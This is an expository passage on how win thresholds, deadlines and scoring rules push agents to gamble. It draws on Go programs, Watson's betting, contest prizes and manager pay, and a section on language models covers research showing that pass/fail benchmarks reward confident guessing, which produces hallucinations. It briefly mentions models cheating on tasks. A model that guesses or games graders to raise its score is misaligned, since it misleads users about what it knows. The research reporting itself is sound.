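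An imaginary bonus sometimes helped a program that was far behind a weaker player. The researchers had expected a program that overrated its position to play solidly until its opponent made a mistake. In games where Black started with two stones and White got 6.5 points, two of the strong networks won less than 5% of the time as White with the real komi, but 12.0% and 22.5% with λ = 0.5. The third network didn't improve, and results with other handicaps were inconsistent.

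In another test, SAI and Leela Zero, a program that maximises only its chance of winning, each played 200 games against the same weak opponent. Two strong amateurs judged 20 wins by each program without knowing which program had played which game. They found no point-losing moves by the winner in 18 of SAI's games and 11 of Leela Zero's. The average winning margin was 16.0 points for SAI and 6.3 for Leela Zero. Leela Zero's wasted points didn't lose it any games against this opponent, since it won all 200, while SAI won 194.

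When SAI played the professional Hayashi Kozo in 2019, the researchers used the real komi alone because they cared most about winning. SAI won all three games. In the first, it appeared to start giving up points once it was ahead.

### KataGo's score term

KataGo adds a small reward for the score to the reward for winning. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives a win a value of 1 and a loss −1, and adds

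c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b),

where x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin KataGo expects at the start of the search, and b is the width of the board. For most of the main training run, c was 0.4.

On a full-sized board, finishing one point above expectation adds 0.013 to KataGo's utility. Turning a loss into a win adds 2, so each percentage point of winning probability is worth 0.02. KataGo will therefore give up at most about two thirds of a percentage point of winning probability for one extra point of score. That is too little to matter much in a close game, but enough to decide between two moves that both win almost every time.

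The arctan function flattens out far from the expected score. Finishing 30 points above expectation adds 0.26, and finishing 60 above adds only 0.32, so a small chance of an enormous win adds little. The total added is always between −0.4 and 0.4, so the narrowest certain win still beats any certain loss.

KataGo's score term should also discourage desperate moves. If a trap raises the chance of winning from 1% to 2% but loses five points on average, the extra wins add 0.02 to the move's value and the lost points subtract roughly 0.06. KataGo would therefore reject the trap, while a program that maximized only its chance of winning would set it.

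Wu added the term to make KataGo more useful for handicap games and for analysing human play. His tests of individual components don't measure the term's effect on playing strength, but they show that training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength when KataGo didn't also learn to predict the final score and who would own each part of the board. This benefit comes from learning from the score, whether or not the program then tries to increase it.

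Wu notes that most other self-taught Go programs give the score no weight. KataGo, which *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) identifies as the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, had winning as its main objective and the score as a secondary one.

### Watson's wagers

Watson, IBM's *Jeopardy!* program, shows how a program built to win handles explicit bets. Some clues are *Daily Doubles*, which only the player who picks them may answer, after betting anything from $5 up to their whole score, or up to a fixed limit if that is higher. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* gives the formula that Watson used:

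E(bet) = p × V(S + bet) + (1 − p) × V(S − bet).

Here p is Watson's estimated chance of answering correctly, S is its score, and V is its probability of winning the game from the resulting position. A neural network learned V from millions of simulated games, using the three players' scores and the number and value of the clues left. The formula is one step of the method used to solve robot football, with learned estimates in place of exact values.

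In one practice game, Watson had $11,000 and its rivals had $4,200 each, with most of the second round still to play. Watson estimated its confidence at 75%, which made the best bet about $9,300. At 45%, the best bet would have been the minimum of $5, and at 85%, the full $11,000. A leader can have good reason to bet heavily when the odds are favourable and much of the game remains.

Near the end, the best bet depended on the scores. A player who has more than twice the second-placed score before the last clue, Final Jeopardy, can't lose, which is called a *lockout*. In another practice game, Watson had $19,800 against $14,300 and $13,000, with four low-value clues left. The best bet was about $12,000, because a correct answer would almost guarantee a lockout. A bet of about $3,000 was better than slightly smaller or larger ones because it preserved Watson's lead.

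The IBM team also applied its endgame method to the last Daily Double in more than 2,200 past games between humans. Its recommended bets averaged $5,380 for leaders and $6,970 for players who were behind, about twice what the contestants had bet.

Watson's position also affected whether it tried to answer ordinary clues, where a wrong answer loses the clue's value. Its usual rule was to answer if it was at least about 50% confident. On a last $2,000 clue before Final Jeopardy, with rivals on $13,000 and $6,600, the best rule changed sharply with Watson's score:

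| Watson's score | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|
| Just below $13,000 | 12% |
| Just above $13,000 | 65% |
| $23,000 | Never answers |
| $25,000 | Any |

If Watson's score was just below $13,000, a correct answer would put it in the lead, while a wrong answer from just above that amount would lose the lead. Watson needed more than $26,000 for a lockout. At $23,000, even a correct answer would leave it short. At $25,000, a correct answer would be enough, and a wrong answer would leave Watson no worse off than not answering.

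In simulations, Watson won 61% of games with an earlier set of betting rules that ignored its confidence. The learned estimates of V raised this to 64%, even when Watson assumed the same confidence for every Daily Double. Using Watson's actual confidence in each category raised it to 67%. This is a large gain for a decision Watson made only about twice a game.

The team nevertheless decided that following the formula exactly took "a frightening amount of risk", so it subtracted a penalty that grew with the spread between the two possible results, and capped how much a wrong answer could reduce Watson's chance of winning. In the game where Watson had $11,000, these changes cut the bet from $9,300 to $6,700. The smaller bet lowered Watson's estimated chance of winning from 76.6% to 76.4%, but raised its chance after a wrong answer by more than 10 percentage points.

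Across all Daily Doubles, the limits reduced the average risk of a bet from 16.4% to 11.3% and lowered the probability of winning a game by about 0.3 percentage points. If V and p had been exact, an agent trying only to win would have had no reason to accept this loss. But both were estimates, and a program that picks the bet with the highest estimate tends to pick one it has overrated. In some late positions, the cap improved Watson's results because the network had been betting too much.

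The team also cared about appearances. In the first series of practice games, it overrode some small Final Jeopardy bets that its calculations favoured, partly because Watson might answer correctly and still lose by betting too little. For the televised match against the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter in February 2011, the team counted second place as half a win. This meant a riskier bet was worthwhile only if it raised Watson's chance of finishing first more than its chance of finishing last.

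## Pass/fail grading and language-model agents

Watson usually answered a clue only if it was at least about 50% confident, because a wrong answer lost as much as a right one gained. Most tests of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, don't penalise wrong answers. A right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. An answer with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 on average, so a model that maximises its score should always guess rather than say "I don't know".

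Pass/fail grading applies a threshold objective to one question at a time. A model without the answer is in much the same position as the football team that is a goal down in the last minute.

### Why guessing survives training

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to explain *hallucinations*, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. In one example, the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has about a 0.3% chance of being right, so under pass/fail grading a guess still has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

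They show that under pass/fail grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the possible answers, because at least one answer always has some chance of being right. The same applies to a model that can search the web, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the search doesn't settle the question.

Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first says "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses and scores 64 on average, but makes about 36 false statements. A ranking by score puts the second model first. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit.

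The errors begin before grading, when a language model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that this stage produces falsehoods even if the text contains none. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would help a model tell a true statement from a false one. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but developers who want high benchmark scores have a reason not to. Kalai and colleagues show that this incentive exists, but they didn't train models under different grading rules to measure its effect.

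### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model has a probability q of being right, answering is worth

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

on average. This is positive only if q is greater than t.

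| Confidence required (t) | Penalty | Value of an answer that is 10% likely to be right | 60% likely | 80% likely | 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.60 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −8.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the level, because a single model can then do well at every level by adjusting how often it answers. They also want the main benchmarks to adopt the rule, since a separate hallucination test would do little to discourage guessing if the best-known rankings still rewarded it.

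The penalty discourages guessing only if the model maximises its average score. Suppose an exam takes off one point for each wrong answer and has a pass mark of 60. A candidate who is sure of 59 points, and has a 10% chance of guessing each remaining question correctly, should guess exactly one. The guess loses 0.8 points on average but gives the best chance of passing. A candidate who is sure of 60 points should leave the other questions blank. With a pass mark, candidates again do best by gambling when behind and playing safe when ahead.

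Training a model to follow the rule has proved difficult. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, used these rewards and put the required confidence in the prompt, but the model guessed about equally often regardless of the level specified. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced much of the problem to the training algorithm. The algorithm generates several responses to each question, subtracts their average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards.

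Suppose two responses are right and two are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, and the calculation leaves them unchanged. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5, so the calculation again gives 1 and −1. The model learns the same thing from both penalties. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the algorithm would turn the second pair into 5 and −5.

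He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high confidence levels as training went on, so that the largest penalties didn't dominate. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and tested it on eight benchmarks. When they raised the required confidence from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When it had to answer everything, it did almost as well as a model trained with pass/fail rewards (57.4% against 58.2%).

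Models can therefore learn to guess less when the reward penalises guessing, but this model's accuracy was still 9 percentage points below the strictest target. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts, it fell short of the required level by an average of 38 points. A penalty can't stop a model from guessing if the model overestimates its chance of being right.

A reward for abstaining has a similar effect. If a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0.3, and a wrong answer earns 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 30% confident. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

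### Scoring the best of several attempts

Developers often let a model try a problem several times and count only its best result. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

This measure is called *pass@k*. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. When attempts earn a score instead of passing or failing, the equivalent measure, *max@k*, is the average highest score.

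Max@k rewards variance even when there is no target to be behind. Take the earlier choice between a safe option that always scores 100 and a gamble that scores 120 with a probability of 30% and 80 otherwise. If only the best attempt counts, the average results are:

| Attempts | Safe option every time | Gamble every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 92.0 |
| 2 | 100 | 100.4 |
| 5 | 100 | 113.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 118.9 |

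Failed attempts don't count against an agent as long as one succeeds, so the gamble becomes the better choice when the agent has two attempts. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. An agent with ten attempts should therefore give up to 1.54 points of average score for each extra point of standard deviation, however well it is doing.

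If the agent makes its attempts one after another, the usual pattern can reverse, so that it gambles after a success and plays safe after a failure. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two attempts. A safe action nearly always scores 0.5, and a risky one scores 1 with a probability of 25% and otherwise nothing. Suppose the safe action works 90% of the time. The agent should try it first. If it works, the agent has 0.5 and can gamble on the second attempt without losing it. If it fails, the agent should play safe again, because the safe action averages 0.45 and the gamble only 0.25. This strategy averages 0.61, compared with 0.59 for taking the safe action first and the gamble second whatever happens.

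Ordinary training maximises the average result of a single attempt. In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) argue that this pushes a model towards a narrow range of safe answers, so its attempts tend to fail together. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning makes the best result worse when a model has many attempts, and proposes training directly for max@k, the best result among k attempts.

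Training for pass@k concentrates on problems the model rarely solves. If p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, rises slightly, pass@k rises by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. With 64 attempts, this multiplier is about 34 when p is 1%, but only 0.08 when p is 10%, because the model will almost certainly solve the problem at least once anyway.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) illustrates the effect on risk with a simple problem. A model aims at a point on a line but lands a random distance away from it. The reward rises as the model lands closer to 1 and drops to zero beyond 1. The more attempts the model has, the closer to 1 it should aim, because more of them can land beyond 1 without spoiling the result.

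They and Ousherovitch and Tewari also trained language models to solve mathematics problems in this way:

| Model | Training | Problems solved in one attempt | Problems solved in several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | For one attempt | 22.2% | 42.6% (16 attempts) |
| Gemma 2 9B | For the best of 8 | 20.7% | 48.4% (16 attempts) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | For one attempt | 51.2% | 56.8% (16 attempts) |
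| Llama 3.1 8B | For the best of 8 | 48.6% | 61.9% (16 attempts) |
| Mistral 7B | Standard | 15.8% | 59.8% (64 attempts) |
| Mistral 7B | For the best of 64 | 13.5% | 67.6% (64 attempts) |

All three models became slightly less reliable on a single attempt but solved more problems over many attempts. Mistral's single-attempt decline could be due to chance, but the other two models show the same trade-off.

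Ousherovitch and Tewari found the same effect in a model that designs proteins. In one task, training for the best of two designs cut the average reward for a single design from 7.3 to 5.4 but raised the average for the best of 32 from 8.9 to 10.0. In another task, this kind of training raised both averages, because ordinary training had settled on a safe but mediocre kind of protein and never reached a much better one. Taking more risk during training can therefore help a model discover better solutions. Walder and Karkhanis also report that changing k during training can improve results for both single and repeated attempts.

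*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) describes pass@k training as mainly a way to keep a model's answers varied so that it explores more. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses an explicitly risk-seeking objective, with a setting chosen to balance single-attempt and repeated-attempt results.

Counting only the best attempt makes sense in mathematics if a checker can discard the wrong answers. If each attempt changed something outside the test, such as a company's database, the score would not count the damage from failed attempts.

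### Language models in competition

Pass/fail grading and max@k give language models a reason to gamble. To find out whether models take more risk when they are behind and time is short, a test has to change how far ahead or behind the model is and how much time is left, separately. Risk-taking in a competition isn't enough evidence, because the model might take just as much risk when ahead. Cheating on a task is evidence only if the model cheats more when it would otherwise fail.

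Models differ widely in how much risk they take in general. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had models play companies racing to develop AI. In each round, every company chooses Safe, which moves it forward one step, or Unsafe, which moves it forward one and a half. The company in front at the end wins a prize of 100, but the more often it chose Unsafe, the more likely it is to lose everything it has earned. In the first five rounds of two-player races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%. People in an earlier experiment with the same game chose it 56% of the time.

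Instructions had an even larger effect. Changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

In races with three to five players, the effect of a company's position depended on both the model and this description:

| Model and description | Unsafe choices when leading or tied for the lead | In the middle | In last place |
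|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no description | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-seeking executive | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no description | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |

The first row looks like gambling from behind, and people in the earlier experiment also chose Unsafe more often when they trailed. But the players' positions resulted from their own choices and weren't assigned by the researchers. Pham and colleagues note that a company that often chooses Unsafe is more likely to lead, which could explain the reversal in the second row. The first row could have a similar explanation. If every company in a race plays safe, they all count as tied leaders, so the leading group includes many players from cautious races.

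A company that is behind also has a reason to choose Unsafe other than catching up. Unsafe pays more than Safe in every two-player round, and only the winner can lose its earnings, so a company that expects to lose should choose Unsafe for the extra income alone.

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, did control how far behind a player was. They had six models play poker at tables of six, normally with 1,000 chips per player. When all the players at a table were copies of the same model, GPT-5.4 chose to enter about 45% of hands and the three most cautious models between 18% and 23%. The researchers then cut one player's chips to 500 or 100, left the others with full stacks, and ran each condition ten times.

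Most models became more cautious with fewer chips. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro clearly entered fewer hands. GPT-5.4 still entered many hands but raised the stakes less often when it had only 100 chips. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. Rong and colleagues conclude that the models showed no general "last-stand" response.

This result doesn't contradict the theory, because these players had no reason to take extra risks to catch up. The prompt contained instructions to choose a legal action and consider table position and stack sizes, but no mention of a final ranking, a target or the number of hands left. A player with 100 chips therefore had fewer chips than its rivals but wasn't behind in any contest described in the prompt. A smaller stack also changes which hands are worth playing, even for a player who only wants to maximize its average winnings.

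### Time limits without a deadline

The AI race doesn't have a visible deadline either. It lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. If it continues past the fifth round, an average of five more rounds remain, however long it has already lasted, so players have no reason to become bolder or more cautious as the rounds pass.

Ekne (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents*, tested models under real time pressure in Risk, a board game of conquest. On each turn, models had 90 seconds to plan and 90 seconds to carry out the plan. A player won by controlling 65% of the territories. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 20 of 32 games, GPT-5.1 won six, Claude Opus 4.7 won four and Kimi K2.6 won two.

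These timers limited how long a model could think, which is different from a deadline for winning. A player who was behind with ten seconds left in a turn could still catch up in a later turn. Ekne counted attacks and conquests but didn't measure whether players took worse odds when they were behind.

Gemini's written plans mentioned the winning condition more often as it got closer to meeting it. They did so in 40% of cases when it held fewer than ten territories, in 70% when it held ten to nineteen, and in all cases when it held twenty or more. The other three models mentioned the condition in at most about 3% of their plans. Gemini's increased attention to the target could lead to either bolder or more careful play.

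A model also has to keep track of the game before it can respond to the score and the clock. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, on the rules of the AI race. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the position only 22% of the time and calculated an expected payoff only 17% of the time. The result may not apply to stronger models, but it shows that a model can make plausible-looking moves without keeping track of its position in the game.

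### An experiment that would test the mechanism

None of these three studies varied the margin and the time left separately, so they don't show whether language models gamble because they are behind with little time left. A simple experiment could test this. A model needs a certain number of points to win and chooses one option for all the remaining rounds. The safe option earns one point every round. The gamble has a 30% chance of earning three points and otherwise earns nothing, for an average of 0.9 points per round.

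The safe option is certain to succeed if there are enough rounds left and certain to fail if there aren't. With up to three points needed, a single win is enough for the gamble, so it succeeds 30% of the time with one round left, 51% with two and 66% with three. The best choices are:

| Points needed | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
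| 2 | Gamble | Safe | Safe |
| 3 | Gamble | Gamble | Safe |

The researchers would assign the nine combinations at random, run each one many times with different wordings, and check that the model could calculate its chances. A model that favored risk regardless of the score or the clock would gamble in every cell. One that reacted only to the score would gamble across the bottom row, and one that reacted only to the clock would do so down the first column. Only a model that combined the two would follow the diagonal pattern in the table.

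A second group of runs would use the same numbers but reward the model for each point instead of for reaching the target. The safe option would then be best in every cell, so a model that still gambled when it was three points short with one round left might be imitating the way people chase losses.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues' coin game has only part of this design, because it varies the number of rounds but has no target to reach.

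## Changing the objective to remove the gamble

An agent that earns a reward for every point and has no target to reach gains nothing by gambling when behind. Few designers can switch to this objective entirely, because they care whether the agent reaches the target. They can instead add a reward for the margin, count what happens after the horizon, divide the prizes differently, or restrict what the agent can do or see.

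### Paying for the margin as well as the result

In the last step of McMillen and Veloso's robot football, a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Suppose the team also receives w times its final goal difference. On average, attacking lowers the goal difference by 0.25, defending lowers it by 0.01, and balanced play leaves it unchanged.

For a team one goal behind, attacking is then worth −0.75 − 0.25w and balanced play −0.95, so attacking stops being best once w passes 0.8. For a team one goal ahead, defending is worth 0.98 − 0.01w and balanced play 0.95, so defending stops being best once w passes 3. These values leave out the reward for the current margin, which is the same for every play.

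| Weight on each goal | Best play one goal behind | Chance of a draw | Best play one goal ahead | Chance of a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Offensive | 25% | Defensive | 98% |
| 1 | Balanced | 5% | Defensive | 98% |
| 4 | Balanced | 5% | Balanced | 95% |

Any weight between 0.8 and 3 stops the trailing team from attacking but leaves the leading team on the defensive. A weight above 3 changes how both teams play, but it makes one goal count for more than the difference between a win and a defeat.

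The weight needed also depends on the time left. With two steps left, a team one goal behind no longer attacks on that step once w passes 0.43. If w is 0.5, the team plays balanced on that step but attacks on the last one, so a small weight can postpone the gamble without removing it.

Each cutoff is the gamble's improvement in the expected result divided by the drop in the average goal margin (0.20/0.25 and 0.03/0.01). A gamble that lowers the average margin only slightly therefore remains worthwhile even when the margin has a large weight, and one that doesn't lower it remains worthwhile at any weight. Suppose an agent needs 110 points and can choose between a certain 100 and a bet with equal chances of 120 and 80. Both options average 100, so the agent still bets even if it is also rewarded for its average margin.

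To stop a fair bet, the designer has to penalise the spread of results directly. This bet has a variance of 400 and raises the chance of success from zero to 50%, so a penalty of more than 0.00125 per unit of variance would be enough to deter it. The penalty would also discourage risks that the designer might want the agent to take, such as a slightly uncertain investment with a much better average return.

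KataGo gives the score a small weight in its objective, while SAI changes the imaginary target. Similarly, the proposed penalty for language models' wrong answers makes a failed guess worse than no answer.

### Counting value after the horizon

Rewarding the margin doesn't fix truncation, because the reward still leaves out everything after the end of the run. Pardo and colleagues propose fixing this with *partial-episode bootstrapping*. Bootstrapping means estimating the value of an action by adding the reward received to the agent's estimate of what the next state is worth. A standard program sets that estimate to zero when a run ends. This is correct if the robot has fallen and can receive no more reward, but wrong if the designer has stopped the simulation.

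Partial-episode bootstrapping treats the two kinds of ending differently. It moves the agent's estimate towards a target y, where

y = r, if the task itself ended the run

y = r + γv(s′), otherwise, including when time ran out.

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and v(s′) is the agent's current estimate of that state's value. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, gives later rewards slightly less weight.

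In the Last Moment problem, a standard program assigns a value of 1 to jumping into the trap on the last step. Partial-episode bootstrapping with γ at 0.99 also counts the later penalties, which lowers the jump's value to −98, so the agent stays out of the trap.

Pardo and colleagues used partial-episode bootstrapping to train the one-legged robot Hopper on runs of only 200 steps. It then hopped for at least a million steps, about two hours. Diving at the time limit no longer helps, because a robot in mid-dive is about to fall and its state has little value. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to a series of targets. Training runs lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the agent trained with bootstrapping reached far more targets than the standard one.

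The method needs good estimates for the states where runs get cut off. An agent that has never been in the trap cannot estimate how bad it is. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend starting runs from widely varied states, so that the agent experiences what follows the states where other runs end.

Partial-episode bootstrapping doesn't remove a threshold. If the exit in Queue of Cars really closes at the deadline, the deadline is part of the task and there is no later value to count. A designer who used the method anyway would train the agent as if the exit stayed open. If later rewards counted in full, the agent would always wait in the queue, because the queue eventually reaches the exit without risking a crash. With one slot to go and one step left, it would succeed 50% of the time instead of 80%.

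### Larger penalties and longer horizons

Jarne Ornia and colleagues look for ways to correct their AI assistant, which gives an extreme answer when the user's patience is low and the conversation is nearly over. Penalising the worst outcome, a very dissatisfied user, more heavily would not correct this. With a budget of 10, the assistant already counts the loss of 100 as a loss of 10, and it would count a loss of 1,000 the same way. In the last round, the extreme answer would still be worth 9 and the moderate answer 8. A heavier penalty makes a difference only at budgets above 100, where the assistant already prefers the moderate answer.

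The floor on losses doesn't limit bonuses. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a designer can steer the agent away from a bad outcome by adding a large enough bonus to the results of another action, as long as that action has no possible results in common with the one that causes the bad outcome. For the assistant, the vague request for more detail is such an action, because it always leaves the user neutral. In the last round, a bonus of more than 8 for a neutral user makes the vague request the best choice. The user then gets something worth 1, when a moderate answer would have been worth 7 on average.

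A bonus for satisfied users would not help, because the extreme answer satisfies them more often than the moderate one does. The researchers argue that if the vague request weren't available, no change to the rewards could rule out the worst outcome at low budgets. But under their own numbers, a bonus of more than 20 for leaving a user mildly dissatisfied would make the moderate answer best in the last round, because only that answer can have that outcome. This is an unattractive fix, since it would reward the assistant for disappointing people.

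Where possible, it is simpler to remove the floor by scoring the whole loss even if the conversation has ended. The extreme answer is then worth 4.5 and the moderate one 7. A designer can do this in a simulation, but a lender can't collect money that a bankrupt firm doesn't have.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also consider lengthening the horizon, so that the agent has more to lose by being cut off. They estimate that the number of extra rounds needed is roughly proportional to the agent's expected total earnings divided by the safer action's advantage in survival probability. In the earlier example, the assistant gives up 66 points by building up the user's patience with vague answers, but avoids about a 10% risk of ending the conversation. This is better if the rest of the conversation is worth more than about 660 points, or 94 rounds at 7 points each. If the risk were only 5%, it would take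 about 190 rounds.

A longer horizon therefore works better against gambles that are likely to go wrong than against those that carry a small risk of disaster. Unless the horizon keeps moving forward, the agent eventually reaches its last few rounds and has the same incentive as before.

Moving a deadline doesn't remove a threshold either. The agent that is 3 behind and has the safe action and gamble from the earlier table should start gambling when 12 units of time remain, whether the contest lasts 16 units or 60.

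### Dividing the prizes more equally

A tournament organiser can change the incentive to gamble by changing the prizes. Nutz and Zhang (2021), in *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, study players whose scores move at random and who each decide when to stop. A player whose score reaches zero is out. Players see only their own scores, and the organiser awards the prizes by rank once everyone has stopped.

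Suppose ten players start with 100 points and their scores have no tendency to rise or fall. If nine of them stopped at once, the tenth could play on until reaching either 101 or zero. The tenth would reach 101 first 99% of the time and win the contest outright, so the others have to keep playing too.

How long they gamble depends on the prizes. Nutz and Zhang's formulas give these average results for two ways of dividing the same prize money. In the last two columns, scores have a volatility of 1 and fall by an average of 0.01 per unit of time.

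| Prizes | Average player, fair game | Best player, fair game | Average player, falling scores | Best player, falling scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 100 | 526 | 47 | 166 |
| Equal prizes for the top nine | 100 | 111 | 98 | 105 |

With a single prize in the fair game, some players aim for scores of nearly 1,000, and half the players finish with less than 2. With nine equal prizes, a player only has to avoid coming last, and nobody goes beyond 111. When scores tend to fall, players lose points on average for every extra moment they play. The single prize keeps them gambling about 30 times as long as nine prizes do, so the average player loses more than half the starting score.

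Nutz and Zhang prove that more equal prizes always shorten the gambling. Such prizes raise the average result if scores tend to fall and lower it if scores tend to rise. But an organiser who cares only about the best result, such as a firm running a design competition, should always offer a single prize, even when scores tend to fall. An organiser who wants to maximise the score of the fifth-placed player out of ten in a fair game should give equal prizes to the top seven.

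This model does not include effort, so it leaves out how equal prizes affect players' effort and their decisions to quit. Liu studied the effect on quitting.

Charging contestants can make them gamble more. *Submission Fees in Risk-Taking Contests* (Whitmeyer, 2021) adds a fee that players pay only if they submit their final score. Suppose two players start at 100 in a fair game with one prize. Without a fee, neither goes beyond 200. With a fee of 20% of the prize, they go as high as 250, and each ends at zero 20% of the time. The fee makes a low score not worth submitting, so players have less reason to protect one.

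### Option pay and the manager's horizon

Replacing a bonus for reaching a target with a share of the gains above it removes the reason to protect a narrow lead. That share is a call option, so more volatility makes it worth more. But Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, shows that a manager who dislikes risk and can't sell or hedge the option won't necessarily take more risk in every position.

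Suppose a manager values each doubling of wealth equally, has 2 in savings and fixed pay, and will receive 20% of a fund's value above 100. Just before the payment date, the fund is worth 200, so the manager's total wealth is 22. A 1% fall in the fund costs the manager 0.4, or 1.8% of their wealth. To return to a comfortable level of risk, the manager holds a percentage of the fund in shares that is only 55% of the percentage they would choose for their own money. The formula in NYU Stern's lecture slides *Managerial Risk Incentives* gives 52.5% if the manager's share of the gains doubles to 40%, so a larger option on the fund's gains leads to less risk.

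When a manager is far behind, however, the optimal policy in Carpenter's model makes the fund's volatility rise without limit as its value falls towards zero. The fund ends up either well above the level at which the option pays or far below it. Option pay can therefore restrain a manager who is ahead but still leave one who is behind with an incentive to gamble.

Evidence from CEOs suggests that options increase risk in practice. Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, studied multi-year pay plans whose design caused the timing of large new grants to vary. A 10% increase in new options raised the volatility of a company's shares by 2.8% to 4.2%, largely because the company borrowed more. The options' exercise price equalled the share price when they were granted, so the CEOs were not in the position of Carpenter's manager with a large gain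 to protect.

A cap on pay can help. Suppose a manager keeps a fifth of everything above 100. A 1% chance of reaching 1,000 earns the manager 1.8 on average, while a 50% chance of reaching 110 earns 1. If pay can't exceed 5, the first bet is worth only 0.05, and the manager takes the second. Flor, Frimor and Munk (2011) find that capping pay can be important when options encourage too much risk. But a manager who has reached the cap gains nothing from doing better, and so has a reason to play safe again.

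The manager's horizon matters as much as the shape of the payoff. Panageas and Westerfield (*High-water marks*, 2009) study a risk-neutral hedge-fund manager who has no fixed end date and earns a share of any rise above the fund's previous peak, or *high-water mark*. The manager's best policy is to keep a constant fraction of the fund in risky assets, not to borrow without limit. Panageas and Westerfield conclude that option-like pay encourages excessive risk only when combined with a finite horizon.

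Under a high-water mark contract, the prospect of future fees discourages a manager from gambling. Drechsler (2010), in *Risk Choice Under High-Water Marks*, describes the contract as a series of options, each replaced by one with a higher threshold when it pays out. A large loss makes all the later options harder to reach. A manager with one option and a fixed end date lacks this restraint because there are no later options to lose.

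The manager may still take more risk than investors want. Suppose the risky asset returns 10 percentage points a year more than a deposit and has a volatility of 20%. An investor who values each doubling of wealth equally would hold 2.5 times their wealth in it. Now suppose, in the simplest version of the model, that the manager's discounting and investors' withdrawals together reduce the weight on future fees by 5% a year beyond the interest rate. If the fund has a 5% annual rate of closing for outside reasons, the manager holds 4.5 times the fund's value in the risky asset. If the closure rate is 25%, the holding rises to 8.5 times.

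Drechsler also shows that the result depends on what happens to a manager who fails. Suppose investors dismiss the manager if the fund falls to half its peak, and the manager has poor prospects elsewhere. The manager then cuts the share of risky assets by a third when the fund is 25% below its peak, by two thirds when it is 40% below, and to zero as dismissal approaches. But a manager with a good job to go to, or whose investors tolerate very large losses, takes more risk as the fund falls. Panageas and Westerfield's constant share lies exactly between these cases.

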